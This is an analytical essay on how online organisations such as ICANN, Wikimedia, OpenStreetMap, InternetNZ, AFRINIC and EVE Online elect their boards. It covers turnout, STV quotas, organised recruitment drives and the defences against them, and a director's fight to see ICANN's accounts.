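Few of the Chinese registrants voted. Many had registered so late that their PINs may not have arrived in time, and those who had joined out of national rivalry may have lost interest. The two candidates from China received 2,499 votes between them. Katoh, a Fujitsu manager supported by the Japanese government and several large companies, won 78% of the region's vote.

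The drive also made it harder for anyone else to stand. A committee chosen by ICANN nominated some candidates, and members could nominate others, who each needed online endorsements from 2% of the activated members in their region. ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) set the requirement for Asia and the Pacific at 768. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan had 765 endorsements and was left off the ballot. But 2% of the 38,246 members on that day's list is 764.92, so 765 should have been enough, and the NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not establish why ICANN required three more. Yukika Matsumoto, whom civil society groups in several countries had backed as an alternative to Katoh, also fell short.

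The forum's members said afterwards that they had read the election rules and found nothing that forbade what they did. Until recently, employers and unions in Japan had told people how to vote in national elections too, and few Japanese people regarded this as unfair. But the Japanese groups that backed Matsumoto objected at an ICANN meeting in Yokohama, calling the drive a violation of democratic principles.

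In Germany, the press and online communities led the campaign. The magazine *Der Spiegel* urged readers to register, which the journalist McCullagh (2000) said was why Germany had 4,107 of the 16,919 registrations worldwide by 22 May. By the deadline, Germans accounted for 20,475 of Europe's 35,942 registrations. Müller-Maguhn, the spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, won the European seat with 52% of the vote.

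The magazine may deserve less credit than McCullagh gave it. Its ICANN articles had fewer readers than its other stories, and it published fewer of them towards the end of the registration period, when most people signed up. Germany also had what many regarded as the largest and most active community of internet enthusiasts in Europe. In France, *Le Monde* and other newspapers covered the election, but nothing similar happened there.

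Brazil shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. A campaign for Moura Campos in the last days of registration helped give the country 80% of Latin America's members, which made the result fairly predictable. Most of the Latin Americans interviewed for the study thought people had joined mainly to vote for a particular candidate.

### What outside reviewers could check

The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes national elections, monitored the vote. Its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats* describes the election as largely open, competitive and transparent. But the system relied heavily on people's good faith, and weaknesses in registration made it almost impossible to judge whether the list of voters was accurate, the PINs were secure or the vote was secret.

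The Center's representative had served on the seven-person committee that drafted the election rules, so the Center was partly judging its own work when it approved the overall design. The same involvement makes its criticisms of the registration system more persuasive, since it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study called the election a "qualified success" and considered all five winners competent. It could not estimate how much fraud had occurred. It also could not tell whether an interest group had captured a seat, partly because ICANN did not break down turnout by country. Three losing candidates, Alan Levin, Jeanette Hofmann and Raúl Echeberría, helped to write the study's chapters on their regions.

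Both reviews describe interruptions to the voting itself, but these probably mattered less than the lost letters and overloaded servers, which had already kept far more people from voting. About 2,800 people received an error message in the first twelve hours, and 2,685 of them came back and voted. The system also failed for about forty minutes at the very end, and ICANN extended the deadline by about thirty minutes.

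### How many votes secure a seat

ICANN filled one seat per region, so a candidate needed a majority. Wikimedia and OSI have often filled several seats at once by single transferable vote (STV), a ranked ballot in which a candidate wins on reaching a quota. With V valid votes and s seats, the usual quota is

floor(V / (s + 1)) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. This is the smallest whole number of votes that no more than s candidates can reach. With two seats, for example, it is just over a third of the votes, and three candidates cannot each have more than a third. A group that can deliver a quota of first choices to one candidate is therefore certain of a seat, however everyone else votes.

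The number of valid votes is roughly the roll multiplied by turnout. Dividing the quota by the roll gives a simple approximation:

share of the roll that secures a seat ≈ turnout / (s + 1)

Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to vote, turnout is 10% and there are two seats. The quota is then 3,334 of the 10,000 votes cast, so 3.3% of the people entitled to vote can secure a seat. The quota would rise to 6,667 if turnout doubled, and fall to 2,001 if turnout stayed at 10% but the organisation filled four seats at once.

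This calculation assumes that everyone in the group votes. If its members voted at the same rate as everyone else, the group would have to make up a third of the roll to cast a third of the votes. A small group gains an advantage by getting its people to vote when most others do not, as Japanese employers did in 2000.

A candidate can also win after starting far below the quota, because ballots transfer from eliminated candidates and from winners who have more votes than they need. Oltrepier and colleagues reported that in Wikimedia's 2025 election, Michał Buczyński began with 1,298 votes and won in the fifth round. The first winner, Bobby Shabangu, had 2,258 when he reached the quota. A group needs to fill the quota by itself only if no other voters like its candidate, since a candidate with broad appeal can win with a smaller base.

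With one seat, the formula sets the quota at an ordinary majority. Africa's 130 votes in 2000 made the quota 66, and Quaynor received 67.

OSI's 2025 board elections drew even fewer votes. Affiliated organisations cast 47 valid ballots for two seats, according to Open Source Watch, so 16 organisations voting together could have won one. Individual members cast 148 valid ballots for one seat, and winning it required 75.

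The Python Software Foundation elects the candidates with the most votes. In 2025, thirteen candidates ran for four seats, and Sheena O'Connell won the last seat with 343 votes to Daniele Procida's 328, according to the forum thread *2025 Board election results* (2025). Sixteen more supporters of Procida could have changed the outcome. The system has no quota to guarantee a minority a seat, so a large enough group can take every seat.

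### Turnout since 2021

Wikimedia has the largest roll among the recent elections with published figures. In 2021, 6,873 editors voted for four seats, so the quota (the number of votes that guarantees a seat) was 1,375, or 2.0% of the roll. In 2022, editors cast 5,957 votes for two seats, which gives a quota of 1,986, or 2.9% of the roll. The quota rose despite lower turnout because the foundation was filling two seats instead of four. The 2022 figure is the quota before any adjustment during the count, since the version of STV used that year lowers the quota when ballots run out of ranked candidates (Wikimedia Foundation, 2022).

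The number of voters has changed little since. Wikimedia Foundation (2024) announced close to 6,000 voters for that year's four seats, which put the quota at about 1,200 votes. If Shabangu's 2,258 votes were enough to win one of the two seats in 2025, no more than about 6,800 people can have voted that year.

Other organisations have very different turnout:

| Election | Roll | Votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
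| Internet Society 2025, seat chosen by chapters | 121 eligible chapters | 113 | 93.4% |
| OpenTelemetry governance committee 2025 | 702 eligible contributors | 273 | 38.9% |
| Organization for Transformative Works 2025 | 15,138 eligible members | 2,197 | 14.5% |
| Wikimedia Foundation 2021 | 67,838 eligible editors | 6,873 | 10.1% |
| Wikimedia Foundation 2022 | 67,574 eligible editors | 5,957 | 8.8% |

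The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes access to the internet, had the highest turnout (Biaou, 2025, *Final Results of the 2025 Internet Society Board of Trustees Elections*). Its voters were organised local chapters, whose duties include voting. OpenTelemetry, a project that makes tools for monitoring software, lets its active contributors vote. It received 273 ballots in 2025, down from 299 the year before, from almost the same voter roll (OpenTelemetry, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results*). Turnout at the Organization for Transformative Works, which runs a large archive of fan fiction, fell from 22.8% to 14.5% in a year (*2025 OTW Election Statistics*, 2025). At the Django Software Foundation, which supports a toolkit for building websites, 55% of individual members voted, the highest turnout in recent years, board member thibaudcolas reported in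 *2025 DSF Board Election Results*.

Each organisation defines its voter roll differently, so these percentages don't show whose users care most. Between two successive Python Software Foundation elections, for example, the number of voters rose only 8%, from 569 to 614, but turnout jumped from 39% to 70% because the roll shrank from 1,459 to 877. The most likely reason for the smaller roll is the requirement that members affirm they intend to vote, which removes inactive members without adding new ones.

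OSI's figures, by contrast, can understate turnout. In *OSI’s board of directors in 2025*, a thread on OSI's forum, a participant calculated that turnout among individual members had dropped from 16.4% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2024. The participant then noticed that the membership totals, which had grown from 1,000 to 5,000, probably included people on a free tier who could not vote. The number of voters had barely changed, from 164 in 2022 to 158 in 2024, and OSI received 159 individual ballots in 2025. The apparent collapse may be due entirely to counting people who could not vote.

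To vote in the OpenStreetMap Foundation election that closed on 17 October 2026, a person had to have been a member since 19 July, according to the foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2026/Voting Information and Instructions* (2026). The foundation publishes the anonymous ballots, so anyone can recount them and work out how many votes a seat required.

### Facebook's 30% threshold

None of these electorates is nearly as large as a mass platform's user base. Facebook ran the only real test at that scale. Between 2009 and 2012 it let users vote on changes to its site policies, and it promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users voted and as advisory otherwise.

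Roughly 665,000 of Facebook's 200 million or so users, or 0.3%, took part in its first user vote in April 2009. By the last vote, in December 2012, Facebook had roughly a billion users, and about 670,000 voted, or less than 0.1%. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed Facebook's proposals, which included abolishing the votes. The result would have been binding only if some 300 million people had voted, so Facebook went ahead.

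Facebook's users voted on policies rather than for directors, but its threshold shows that when a vote binds only above a certain turnout, everyone who doesn't vote in effect helps the company keep control of the decision. Under the same threshold, both Wikimedia elections in the table would have been advisory. ICANN's 2000 election would have met the threshold if turnout were measured against activated members, but not if it were measured against registered members. Whoever defines the electoral roll can therefore decide whether a vote binds.

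### Why most people don't vote

Low turnout could mean that users are content with how an organisation is run, or that they have never heard of its board. Users might also reasonably decide that voting isn't worth the hours needed to study the candidates, since one vote is very unlikely to decide the result and one director can make only a small difference. Voting seems even less worthwhile if the board can reject the winner, as at Wikimedia.

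Of the explanations for low turnout, ignorance has the most direct evidence. Months before ICANN's election, *ICANN's Global Elections* (Berman, Harshbarger and colleagues, 2000) warned that most potential voters did not know what ICANN was or did. In a later survey of American "Internet experts", 49% could not identify it. The Wikimedia Foundation had hoped for a turnout of 20% in its 2021 election. Afterwards, it found that some members of its newer communities had not voted because they felt uninformed about how the movement was governed. It also reported apathy in the United States, which might indicate contentment or a belief that voting was pointless.

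Differences between organisations offer some support for the idea that low turnout reflects a refusal to vote. The Python Software Foundation's members elect its whole board in a binding vote, and their turnout is several times that of Wikimedia, where the vote is advisory and covers only some seats. But Python's members chose to join and affirmed that they would vote, while Wikimedia editors are on the electoral roll simply because they edit. Members of the Organization for Transformative Works also elect its board, and 14.5% of them voted, which further complicates the comparison.

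A scandal should give contented nonvoters a new reason to vote and disillusioned ones a new reason to stay away. The 2025 boycott at Wikimedia had no visible effect on participation, but the two effects may have cancelled out, with some angry editors voting for the first time while others stopped.

Much of the variation in turnout may instead depend on whether someone organises the voters. According to a post on Wikimedia's blog, *thoughts on the reduced turnout in the 2022 wmf board elections* (2022), a few communities had always voted at far above the usual rate. In 2021, 36% of eligible editors on the Catalan Wikipedia and 22% on the Ukrainian one voted. In 2022 no community stood out, and the total number of voters fell by 916. Affiliates had also shortened the list of candidates that year, which gave editors less choice, so some of the fall may be due to editors refusing to vote. In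 ICANN's election, too, Europe and Asia had the strongest campaigns and the highest turnout of activated members. North America had the lowest turnout, despite having the most internet users and a close contest.

Wikimedia weakened the vote's formal status when it changed its bylaws in December 2020. This is the closest thing to a test of whether editors stay away because their votes have little force. If they do, turnout should have fallen at the next election, in 2021, but it rose by 1.1 percentage points compared with 2017, and 1,753 more people voted. The foundation had put more effort into reaching voters that year, which may have hidden some loss of faith in the vote. Few editors may also have known that the bylaws had changed.

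## How organised groups win seats, and which defences work

When few people vote, a group can win a seat by enrolling its own voters. If anyone can join an organisation for a small fee, the group only has to pay the fees, make sure its recruits vote the same way, and sign them up too late for anyone to respond. Japanese companies did something similar in ICANN's 2000 election.

The STV quota shows how many recruits the group needs. Suppose V existing members vote for s seats, and g recruits all rank the same candidate first. The recruits are certain of a seat if

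g > V / s

With 300 existing voters and three seats, 101 recruits are enough to win a seat, because they make up just over a quarter of the 401 people voting. Existing members can respond with their own recruitment drive if they hear about the first one before the deadline.

### Campaigning or capture

Capture occurs when an organised group controls seats and its aims differ from those of users as a whole. Recruiting members, endorsing candidates and telling supporters how to vote do not amount to capture, since political parties and trade unions do all three in ordinary elections.

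How people joined and voted is the clearest evidence of whether an organised group captured seats or campaigned for them legitimately. An investigator can check whether members filled in their own forms, whether the organiser admitted its involvement, and whether anyone voted in another person's name. If the organiser is an employer, it also matters whether staff could secretly vote against its wishes. After the election, capture looks much more likely if the winning directors hide a connection to the organiser or steer contracts towards it than if they argue openly for the platform they ran on.

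It is harder to show that a group's aims differ from those of users in general, because long-standing members may be no more typical of users than the newcomers are. A group with one seat on a large board also does not control the board.

### A hundred sign-ups at OpenStreetMap

On 15 November 2018, the membership deadline for voting in the board election, a hundred people joined the OpenStreetMap Foundation, which then had about 1,040 members. According to the foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15*, most of their email addresses were traced to one internet address at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. The community newsletter weeklyOSM reported that the recruits worked for GlobalLogic's Indian subsidiary and that the firm's mapping clients included Apple and Grab.

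The board learned of the sign-ups five days later. It could reject an application without giving a reason, but only within seven days. The directors considered a motion to reject the applications provisionally pending an investigation by the Membership Working Group, the volunteers who look after the membership roll. They voted it down, so all hundred became members. The motion's title, recorded in the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2018-12-20* (2018), refers to "all membership applications from India" from that date, so it would also have covered any Indian mapper who had joined independently.

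The recruits could not vote anyway. The foundation's articles required people to have been members for the full 30 days before the annual meeting on 15 December. The foundation counted from the start of the thirtieth day, so anyone who joined on 15 November had joined slightly too late. It later acknowledged that other legal readings were possible.

GlobalLogic told the board that none of the accounts were fake, asked whether the new members could vote, and then appealed over the deadline. The appeal is good evidence that the company cared about the election. The OSMF Membership Working Group concluded that the employees had not signed up individually and that GlobalLogic's explanations were "contradictory and not credible". The group did not know the motive, but strongly suspected an attempt to influence the result.

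Spreng and Rischard (2019) listed the signs that revealed the campaign. The applicants had joined within a very short time, used the same email provider, left out their OpenStreetMap usernames and typed their names without capitals. Guillaume Rischard, one of the two main investigators, had a stake in the matter because he had stood in the election. But the shared internet address and the uniform forms are strong evidence regardless of who collected them.

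In February 2019 GlobalLogic offered to withdraw the memberships, and the board accepted, so the drive won no seats. It might have failed even if the recruits had voted. The previous election drew 489 ballots, and against that many other voters a group would have needed 245 recruits to be certain of winning one of the two seats. A hundred identical ballots could still have decided a close contest.

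### InternetNZ's new members

The Free Speech Union, a New Zealand campaign group, openly recruited people to join InternetNZ, the nonprofit that manages internet addresses ending in .nz, and had months to do it. In early 2025 InternetNZ was rewriting its constitution. According to Bennett's *InternetNZ disrupted by Free Speech Union*, the draft proposed a smaller board with some appointed members and a focus on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown. InternetNZ told the public broadcaster RNZ (2025) that it was responding to a review of systemic racism. The union called the rewrite undemocratic, and in a February newsletter it urged its supporters to join InternetNZ and oppose the changes.

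InternetNZ's membership rose from 280 at the start of February to 2,110 about a month later, according to the NZ Herald's *InternetNZ sees an explosion in membership*. RNZ gave a starting figure of 300 to 400. InternetNZ replied that the constitutional review had nothing to do with censorship or managing domain names, and that there was "no ideological test" for board candidates.

In July the Free Speech Union put up its chief executive, Jonathan Ayling, and Douglas Brown, a lawyer on its council, for the two vacant seats. In *Ensure InternetNZ respects free speech with us*, the union denied that it wanted to take over institutions to impose its views.

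The union won one of the two seats. InternetNZ (2025) reported 2,785 votes and a turnout of 62.4%, which implies a roll of about 4,460. Turnout the year before was 43%. Ayling, the union's successful candidate, reached the quota of 929 in the fifth round of counting. Dylan Reeve, who was not on the union's slate, took the other seat in the eighth round.

Two quotas come to 1,858 votes, so Brown would have won as well if that many people had followed the union's advice. Membership more than doubled again between March and July, and many of the later recruits may have joined to oppose the union. The five months between the newsletter and the vote gave both sides time to recruit.

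The Free Speech Union's *Instructions for voting in InternetNZ board elections* advised supporters to vote only for its two nominees "to maximise success". This gained the union nothing under STV, because a ballot's lower choices count only after its higher choices have been elected or eliminated. Ranking Reeve or anyone else third could not have hurt Brown. People who followed the advice had no say in the second seat once Brown was eliminated.

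This looks like legitimate campaigning. The union identified itself and stated its aims, its supporters joined a body that was open to them, and an outside auditor, Grant Thornton, verified the election. The union's recruits may not be typical New Zealand internet users, but the few hundred people who had previously elected the board very probably were not typical either, and the organisation is responsible for about 750,000 domain names.

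On the night of the result, the Free Speech Union said its advocates would make free speech "part of every decision" (*Jonathan Ayling Voted Onto InternetNZ Board*, 2025). Ayling's term runs until July 2028, and neither the union's announcement nor InternetNZ's links him to any board decision, so the seat is the only gain that can be credited to the campaign so far.

### Powers of attorney at AFRINIC

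AFRINIC distributes internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network, across Africa. Its voters are network operators, not ordinary users, and they have a direct financial interest in how it manages these scarce addresses. By 2025 it had no board or chief executive, and Gowtamsingh Dabee, a receiver appointed by a court in Mauritius, was running it. It had spent years in litigation, mainly with Cloud Innovation, a company that holds millions of its addresses.

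Dabee held AFRINIC's board election in June 2025, partly online and partly in person. AFRINIC's bylaws allowed one person to carry proxies for at most five other members. The election also accepted powers of attorney, documents authorising someone to act for a member, with no limit on how many one person could hold. ICANN's chief executive pointed out this gap in a letter, *Concerning Allegations Regarding AFRINIC’s Board of Directors’ Election* (Lindqvist, 2025).

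On 23 June people arrived with more than 800 purported powers of attorney, according to a report two days later by ISPA (2025), the association of South African internet providers. AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members. A member's genuine representative came to vote and learned that someone else had already cast that member's vote. In its *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), ISPA said one party claimed to represent nearly half of all members. That is a larger share than the 800 documents would suggest, and ISPA was not neutral, since it had endorsed candidates in the same election.

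It is unclear who organised the powers of attorney. Lindqvist had heard that the Numbers Resource Society (NRS), a group that endorsed its own candidates, appeared to have a list of authorised voters and had used AFRINIC's logo in a campaign message. In his letter, he treated these reports as allegations and asked Dabee whether he knew of documents "fraudulently obtained by NRS or any other third party".

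Dabee announced the cancellation in *Annulation of the 2025 Board Election Process* (2025). A later letter by Lindqvist (2025) referred to Dabee's discovery of one forged power of attorney, which does not show that hundreds of them were false. In a July notice, which Pari (2025) quoted on an ICANN mailing list, Dabee said he could not report the extent of the irregularities while police were investigating. The notice also set out the main change for the new election, which would take place online without proxies or powers of attorney.

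Organised campaigning continued in the rerun of 10 to 12 September. ISPA (2025) publicly urged members to vote for a slate of candidates, which covered every regional seat according to CircleID's *AFRINIC at the Crossroads*. Three of them, Abdelaziz Hilali, Emmanuel Adewale Adedokun and Fiona Asonga, were among the eight winners AFRINIC (2025) announced. The announcement gave no vote totals, so it does not show how much the endorsements helped. ISPA was asking members for their votes, whereas in June some members had found that a stranger had voted on their behalf.

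The new directors chose Adedokun as chair and Hilali as vice-chair, according to AFRINIC. In August 2026 the organisation consulted its members on a redrafted constitution, which includes new rules on proxies. The draft still needed an outside legal review, board approval and a members' vote, according to CADE's *AFRINIC opens second consultation on proposed constitutional amendments* (2026).

The fight for control continued after the election. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reported that Cloud Innovation had appeared on the official company register in October 2026 as a Member, a status that can carry the right to vote and appoint directors under company law. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025. The receiver has demanded the entry's removal, and AFRINIC cites a ruling made eight days after the order that described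 the company as "simply a resource member". If Cloud Innovation succeeds, it may gain influence through the courts that election rules could not prevent.

### How the voting rule changes what a bloc can win

Suppose 1,000 people vote to fill four seats, and 450 of them belong to an organised bloc. Under block voting, everyone can vote for up to four candidates, and the four with the most votes win. The bloc gives each of its four candidates 450 votes. If the other 550 voters split their votes so that no other candidate reaches 450, the bloc wins every seat with a minority of the voters.

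Under STV, the quota is 201 votes. The bloc's first candidate starts with 450, so the surplus of 249 passes to its second candidate. That candidate also needs 201, which leaves 48 for the third. The bloc is therefore certain of two seats, and the other voters can fill the remaining two if they rank one another's candidates.

If they don't, the bloc can do better. Suppose the 550 opponents spread their votes almost evenly across twelve candidates, and each voter ranks only one. None of the twelve then has more than 46 votes, and none gains any when another drops out. The bloc's third candidate, with 48, outlasts all but one of them and wins a seat.

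| Voting rule | Seats for the bloc if opponents scatter | Seats for the bloc if opponents unite behind four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Block voting | 4 | 0 |
| STV | 2, or 3 if opponents rank only one candidate each | 2 |

As the last column shows, STV protects organised minorities as well as limiting them. Under block voting, 550 people who agreed on a slate would keep the bloc from winning any seats. If an organisation adopts STV to stop one faction from winning every seat, that faction will probably still win some.

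### The players' council of EVE Online

EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players form rival alliances, has tested STV against very disciplined voters. Its publisher, CCP, lets players elect the Council of Stellar Management, which advises the company but has no legal authority over it. By 2011 CCP was discussing ideas with the council and using its views to set development priorities, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011). Alliances that fight over territory in "null sec", the lawless part of the game, organised votes to win several seats that year.

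CCP's *CSM 7* reported that 59,109 accounts voted in 2012, a turnout of 16.6%. One candidate received more than 10,000 votes, far more than he needed, while thousands of other votes went to candidates who lost. CCP introduced the single transferable vote (STV) the following year.

CCP's *CSM8 Election Statistics* shows that one bloc cast 3,964 identical ballots in 2013, about 8% of the total. Roughly 44% of each ballot's value went towards electing the bloc's first choice, 39% to its second, 16% to a candidate lower on the ballot and 1% to another. Most winners needed 3,106 votes, so the bloc had enough for about 1.3 seats. It helped elect four of the fourteen members, but other voters supplied most of their support.

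CCP calculated that 85% of votes affected the outcome, compared with 53% in 2012. The 53% counts only the top seven places, and the 2012 figure for the full council of fourteen was 30%, so the improvement was larger than it first appears. However, the old system was not block voting, so these figures are not a direct test of the example of the 450 voters.

Blocs still do well. In the election that ended in November 2026, Goonswarm Federation, one of the game's largest alliances, had 6,470 accounts cast the same ballot, out of 32,675 votes in total. wilhelm2451 (2026), a member of the alliance, reported in the blog post *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* that it won three of the ten elected seats. Its fifth of the votes was enough for two quotas of about 2,970 each, and transfers from other voters helped its third candidate win in round 22. Two other alliances, Fraternity and Brave,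 had 2,029 and 1,081 accounts follow their recommended ballots. Neither had enough votes to fill a quota, but each had a member elected.

A year earlier, 49,870 accounts had voted, according to CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025), and each could claim an in-game reward for voting. The same 6,470 ballots would have been 13% of that total, enough for one quota but not two.

CCP fills two more places itself, from the candidates who finished eleventh to twentieth. It says this is to round out the council's expertise. wilhelm2451 thinks the company can also pick people who will repeat what it has already decided.

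Members must also accept a non-disclosure agreement, which lets CCP discuss unreleased plans with them but makes it hard for voters to judge what their representatives argued for. CCP's *Timeline for CSM 14 Election* required candidates to give their real names and a copy of their passports, partly so that the company could enforce the agreement. A 2016 revision of the council's rules, covered by Imperium News, added a way to remove members.

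The best evidence that a member influenced the game comes from before STV. A player on the fifth and sixth councils created a system that let players rank the issues discussed at meetings with CCP. Engadget's *EVE Online's seventh CSM results are in* (2012) called it the cornerstone of the Crucible expansion, a major update, because it gave the company a clear list of the fixes players wanted. CCP did use the system, but this praise appeared in a profile of the same player as a candidate for re-election, and CCP might have made many of the fixes anyway. wilhelm2451 is much less impressed by the null-sec blocs' record and says CCP has long ignored their representatives, which would be harder to do if a bloc controlled seats on a legal board.

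### What each defence stops, and whom it keeps out

A waiting period takes little effort to run, and in 2018 one kept GlobalLogic's recruits from voting, though only by a single day and on a debatable reading of the articles. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's current 90-day wait gives volunteers more time to investigate suspicious sign-ups. It would not have stopped the Free Speech Union's first recruits, who joined about five months before the vote. Alliances of established players also easily meet a rule like the minimum account age of 30 days in CCP's *CSM5 Election*. A wait also excludes people who hear about a controversy shortly before an election and join because of it.

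Spreng and Rischard wanted the foundation's board to have more than seven days to reject applicants. More time would help the board block sham memberships, but it would also give sitting directors more power over who can vote them out. The board found a better compromise in 2011, when many people associated with the company Skobbler applied shortly before an election. Nobody suspected wrongdoing, but they would have made up about a tenth of the voters. The board admitted them from the day after the annual meeting, so they couldn't affect that year's result.

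Identity checks stop people from voting in someone else's name. For AFRINIC's September rerun, each member had to submit a form naming its voter. AFRINIC then notified all the member's registered contacts, who could object, and planned to publish the full list of voters. Unlike the June election, the rerun produced a board. AFRINIC also banned powers of attorney for the rerun, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

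The June election also had strict checks, but only for people who wanted to vote online. They had to provide notarised statements, and ICANN heard that some had trouble getting them. Others could bring hundreds of powers of attorney to the meeting. The checks made voting harder for honest members but left the easier route to fraud open. APNIC, AFRINIC's counterpart in the Asia-Pacific region, has a simpler method. Only the member organisation's main contact, or someone that contact has authorised, can vote, and they log in to the organisation's existing account with multifactor authentication (APNIC, 2026).

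None of this would have caught GlobalLogic if its hundred members were real employees, as the company said, because an identity check can confirm who someone is but not whether they joined freely.

Limits on proxies failed at AFRINIC because people could use powers of attorney instead. A complete ban is harder to evade, and online voting makes one easier to accept, since members no longer have to travel or send someone. However, AFRINIC's draft constitution would allow powers of attorney again. Holders would have to submit them at least 14 days before a meeting, and AFRINIC could refuse any it had been unable to verify. The draft limits proxies to one per person, but only for Registered Members, who are the directors. It sets no maximum for powers of attorney, so if the members adopt it, their protection will depend on how well staff can check several hundred documents in two weeks.

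Limits on how many directors may share an employer prevent one company's staff from filling a board. They don't stop a company from enrolling voters to support a friendly outsider, and at some foundations a company can hold a sponsor's seat regardless. It is also hard to define which group the limit should apply to. Goonswarm's three winners in 2026 came from two of the alliance's corporations, the smaller player organisations within it. The alliance would have lost one seat under a limit of one member per corporation, and two under a limit of one per alliance. In either case, the bloc could have ranked sympathetic candidates from elsewhere. Such a limit would also exclude a well-qualified candidate because a colleague had already won.

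STV is the only one of these defences that doesn't require anyone to decide who is a legitimate voter. But voters have to rank many candidates to get the most from their ballots. In EVE's 2013 election, ballots that ranked a single candidate lost 52% of their value on average, while those that ranked fourteen lost less than 1%. Organised groups can give their supporters a complete list to copy, while newcomers who recognise only one name are the most likely to waste their votes.

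Spreng and Rischard also recommended recruiting more members, which they called "resilience by numbers". Turnout in InternetNZ's 2024 election was 43%, so if the roll was between 280 and 400, only about 120 to 170 people voted. Between 60 and 90 recruits voting the same way could have secured one of the two seats. In 2025, 2,785 people voted, and a new group would need almost 1,400 recruits to win a seat against that turnout. But many of those voters joined because of a single dispute, and the protection will last only as long as they keep voting.

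## What elected directors are told and what they may say

A newly elected director depends at first on what the organisation's staff choose to pass on. Staff know far more about the organisation than directors can easily find out, a gap economists call information asymmetry. Appointed directors face it too, but elected directors have often won their seats by questioning how managers run the organisation, and they need facts from those same managers to check their suspicions.

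### How staff come to know more than directors

Much of the gap between staff and directors comes from how much time each has for the work. Staff work on the organisation every day, while most directors are volunteers with other jobs. At ICANN in 2002, the chief executive was the only paid director. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2002), ICANN's lawyer says the board gathered every quarter for about a week and spent one day of it on the board meeting itself. Two-thirds of the directors lived outside the United States, where ICANN had its only office.

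Staff also write most of the board's papers. Karl Auerbach, the critic whom North American users had elected to ICANN's board, published notes on its meetings. In *Diary*, Auerbach (2002) wrote that most of the resolutions for a meeting in Accra that March reached directors only a few hours in advance, and some only as the meeting began. One of the resolutions halted work on an independent panel to review ICANN's decisions. He abstained on two others because he had not had time to learn about them. At an earlier meeting, he could not submit two resolutions of his own because of a rule giving the public 48 hours to read proposals. Auerbach was not a neutral observer, since he wanted the board to dismiss ICANN's management, but directors who receive a resolution only hours before a meeting can do little except trust whoever wrote it.

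Some decisions never reach the full board. In July 2002 ICANN's executive committee, a smaller group of directors, dealt with the chief executive's expenses and a payment of $125,000 to a consultant. In *Diary July 19, 2002*, Auerbach (2002) complained that nobody had told him what the expenses were or who the consultant was.

Sending directors more documents doesn't close the gap in what they know, because staff still choose what to send. ICANN's lawyer offered to show the judge file drawers full of material that directors had received. The judge replied that taking the job seriously also meant "occasionally checking on a couple of things yourself". This matters even if staff aren't hiding anything, because anyone who condenses a year's work into a few pages has to leave most of it out, and will tend to leave out whatever seems unimportant to them.

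Elected directors can also get information from the people who voted for them, a source staff don't control. If staff report that Wikipedia's editors want a new feature, an elected trustee can ask some editors, unless the plan is confidential. In that case the trustee has to rely on the same papers as the rest of the board. The non-disclosure agreement for EVE Online's player council creates this problem, and the Open Source Initiative's board agreement goes further by restricting what directors may say in public after a decision.

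### Auerbach asks to see the accounts

Auerbach asked to see ICANN's general ledger, the master record of its transactions, soon after he joined the board in November 2000. He repeated the request in writing on 3 December. The chief executive, Michael Roberts, replied that no director had asked for this before, that ICANN would need a written procedure, and that its lawyer would be in touch within a couple of weeks. Auerbach later told the court that nobody contacted him (*Declaration of Petitioner Karl Auerbach in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2002).

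In March 2001 Auerbach asked again, and also requested the accounts of the ICANN body that developed domain name policy. He believed ICANN was handling money for this body outside its own budget. The board's chair, Vint Cerf, agreed Auerbach had a right to see financial records. Roberts pointed out that other directors had been content to rely on the audit committee and the outside auditors. Roberts left that month. His successor, Stuart Lynn, sent out a two-page procedure on 2 September, nine months after the written request.

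Three weeks later Auerbach sent Lynn a full list of what he wanted to inspect and copy:

- the general ledger since ICANN's creation, preferably in a form he could load into a spreadsheet;
- any separate ledgers for money that ICANN held outside the general ledger;
- the employee handbook and the agreements that new employees signed;
- the law firm's engagement letters, its notices of conflicts of interest, ICANN's waivers of those conflicts, and detailed invoices;
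- logs of certain international trips by officers other than the chief executive.

Lynn answered on 5 October that Auerbach could read the material at ICANN's office in Marina del Rey, near Los Angeles, if he first signed Lynn's letter. The letter required Auerbach to treat any document whose status he questioned as confidential until Lynn replied. He could bring only advisers whom ICANN accepted. He would read the records on paper and could then ask for copies, which ICANN could refuse. Auerbach lived more than 300 miles away and wanted to study the records properly in his own office.

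Auerbach refused to sign, arguing that as a director he already owed ICANN a duty of confidentiality and that the law, not the chief executive, set the limits of that duty. On 27 October he offered a compromise in which he named his advisers, a lawyer and an accountant, and promised seven days' notice before disclosing anything to anyone other than them and their firms. Lynn accepted the advisers but rejected the offer. In November the audit committee found Lynn's conditions reasonable. According to Auerbach, it had not seen his compromise or invited him to make his case. That same month Lynn emailed him the travel logs, the only item on the list that he received without a dispute.

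Auerbach sued on 18 March 2002, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. ICANN (2002) replied the next day that it had never prevented him from inspecting anything. The audit committee's chair, Phil Davidson, said he had followed the procedure and had seen all the records "with no hindrance whatsoever". ICANN added that Auerbach was the only director to object and had gone to court without using his right to appeal to the full board.

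Davidson's experience suggests that the procedure could work for a director whom management trusted. But the procedure gave the final decision to the board majority that Auerbach had been elected to challenge.

### The court's terms

Judge Dzintra Janavs of Los Angeles Superior Court ruled for Auerbach on 29 July 2002. California law gives every director of a nonprofit "the absolute right at any reasonable time" to inspect and copy its records. Her *Tentative Decision* (2002), which she confirmed at the hearing that day, held that a court, but not a corporation, may put conditions on this right. ICANN's bylaws called for "reasonable procedures" to protect confidential information, but she found that ICANN's procedures restricted directors unreasonably and that the board had apparently never adopted them.

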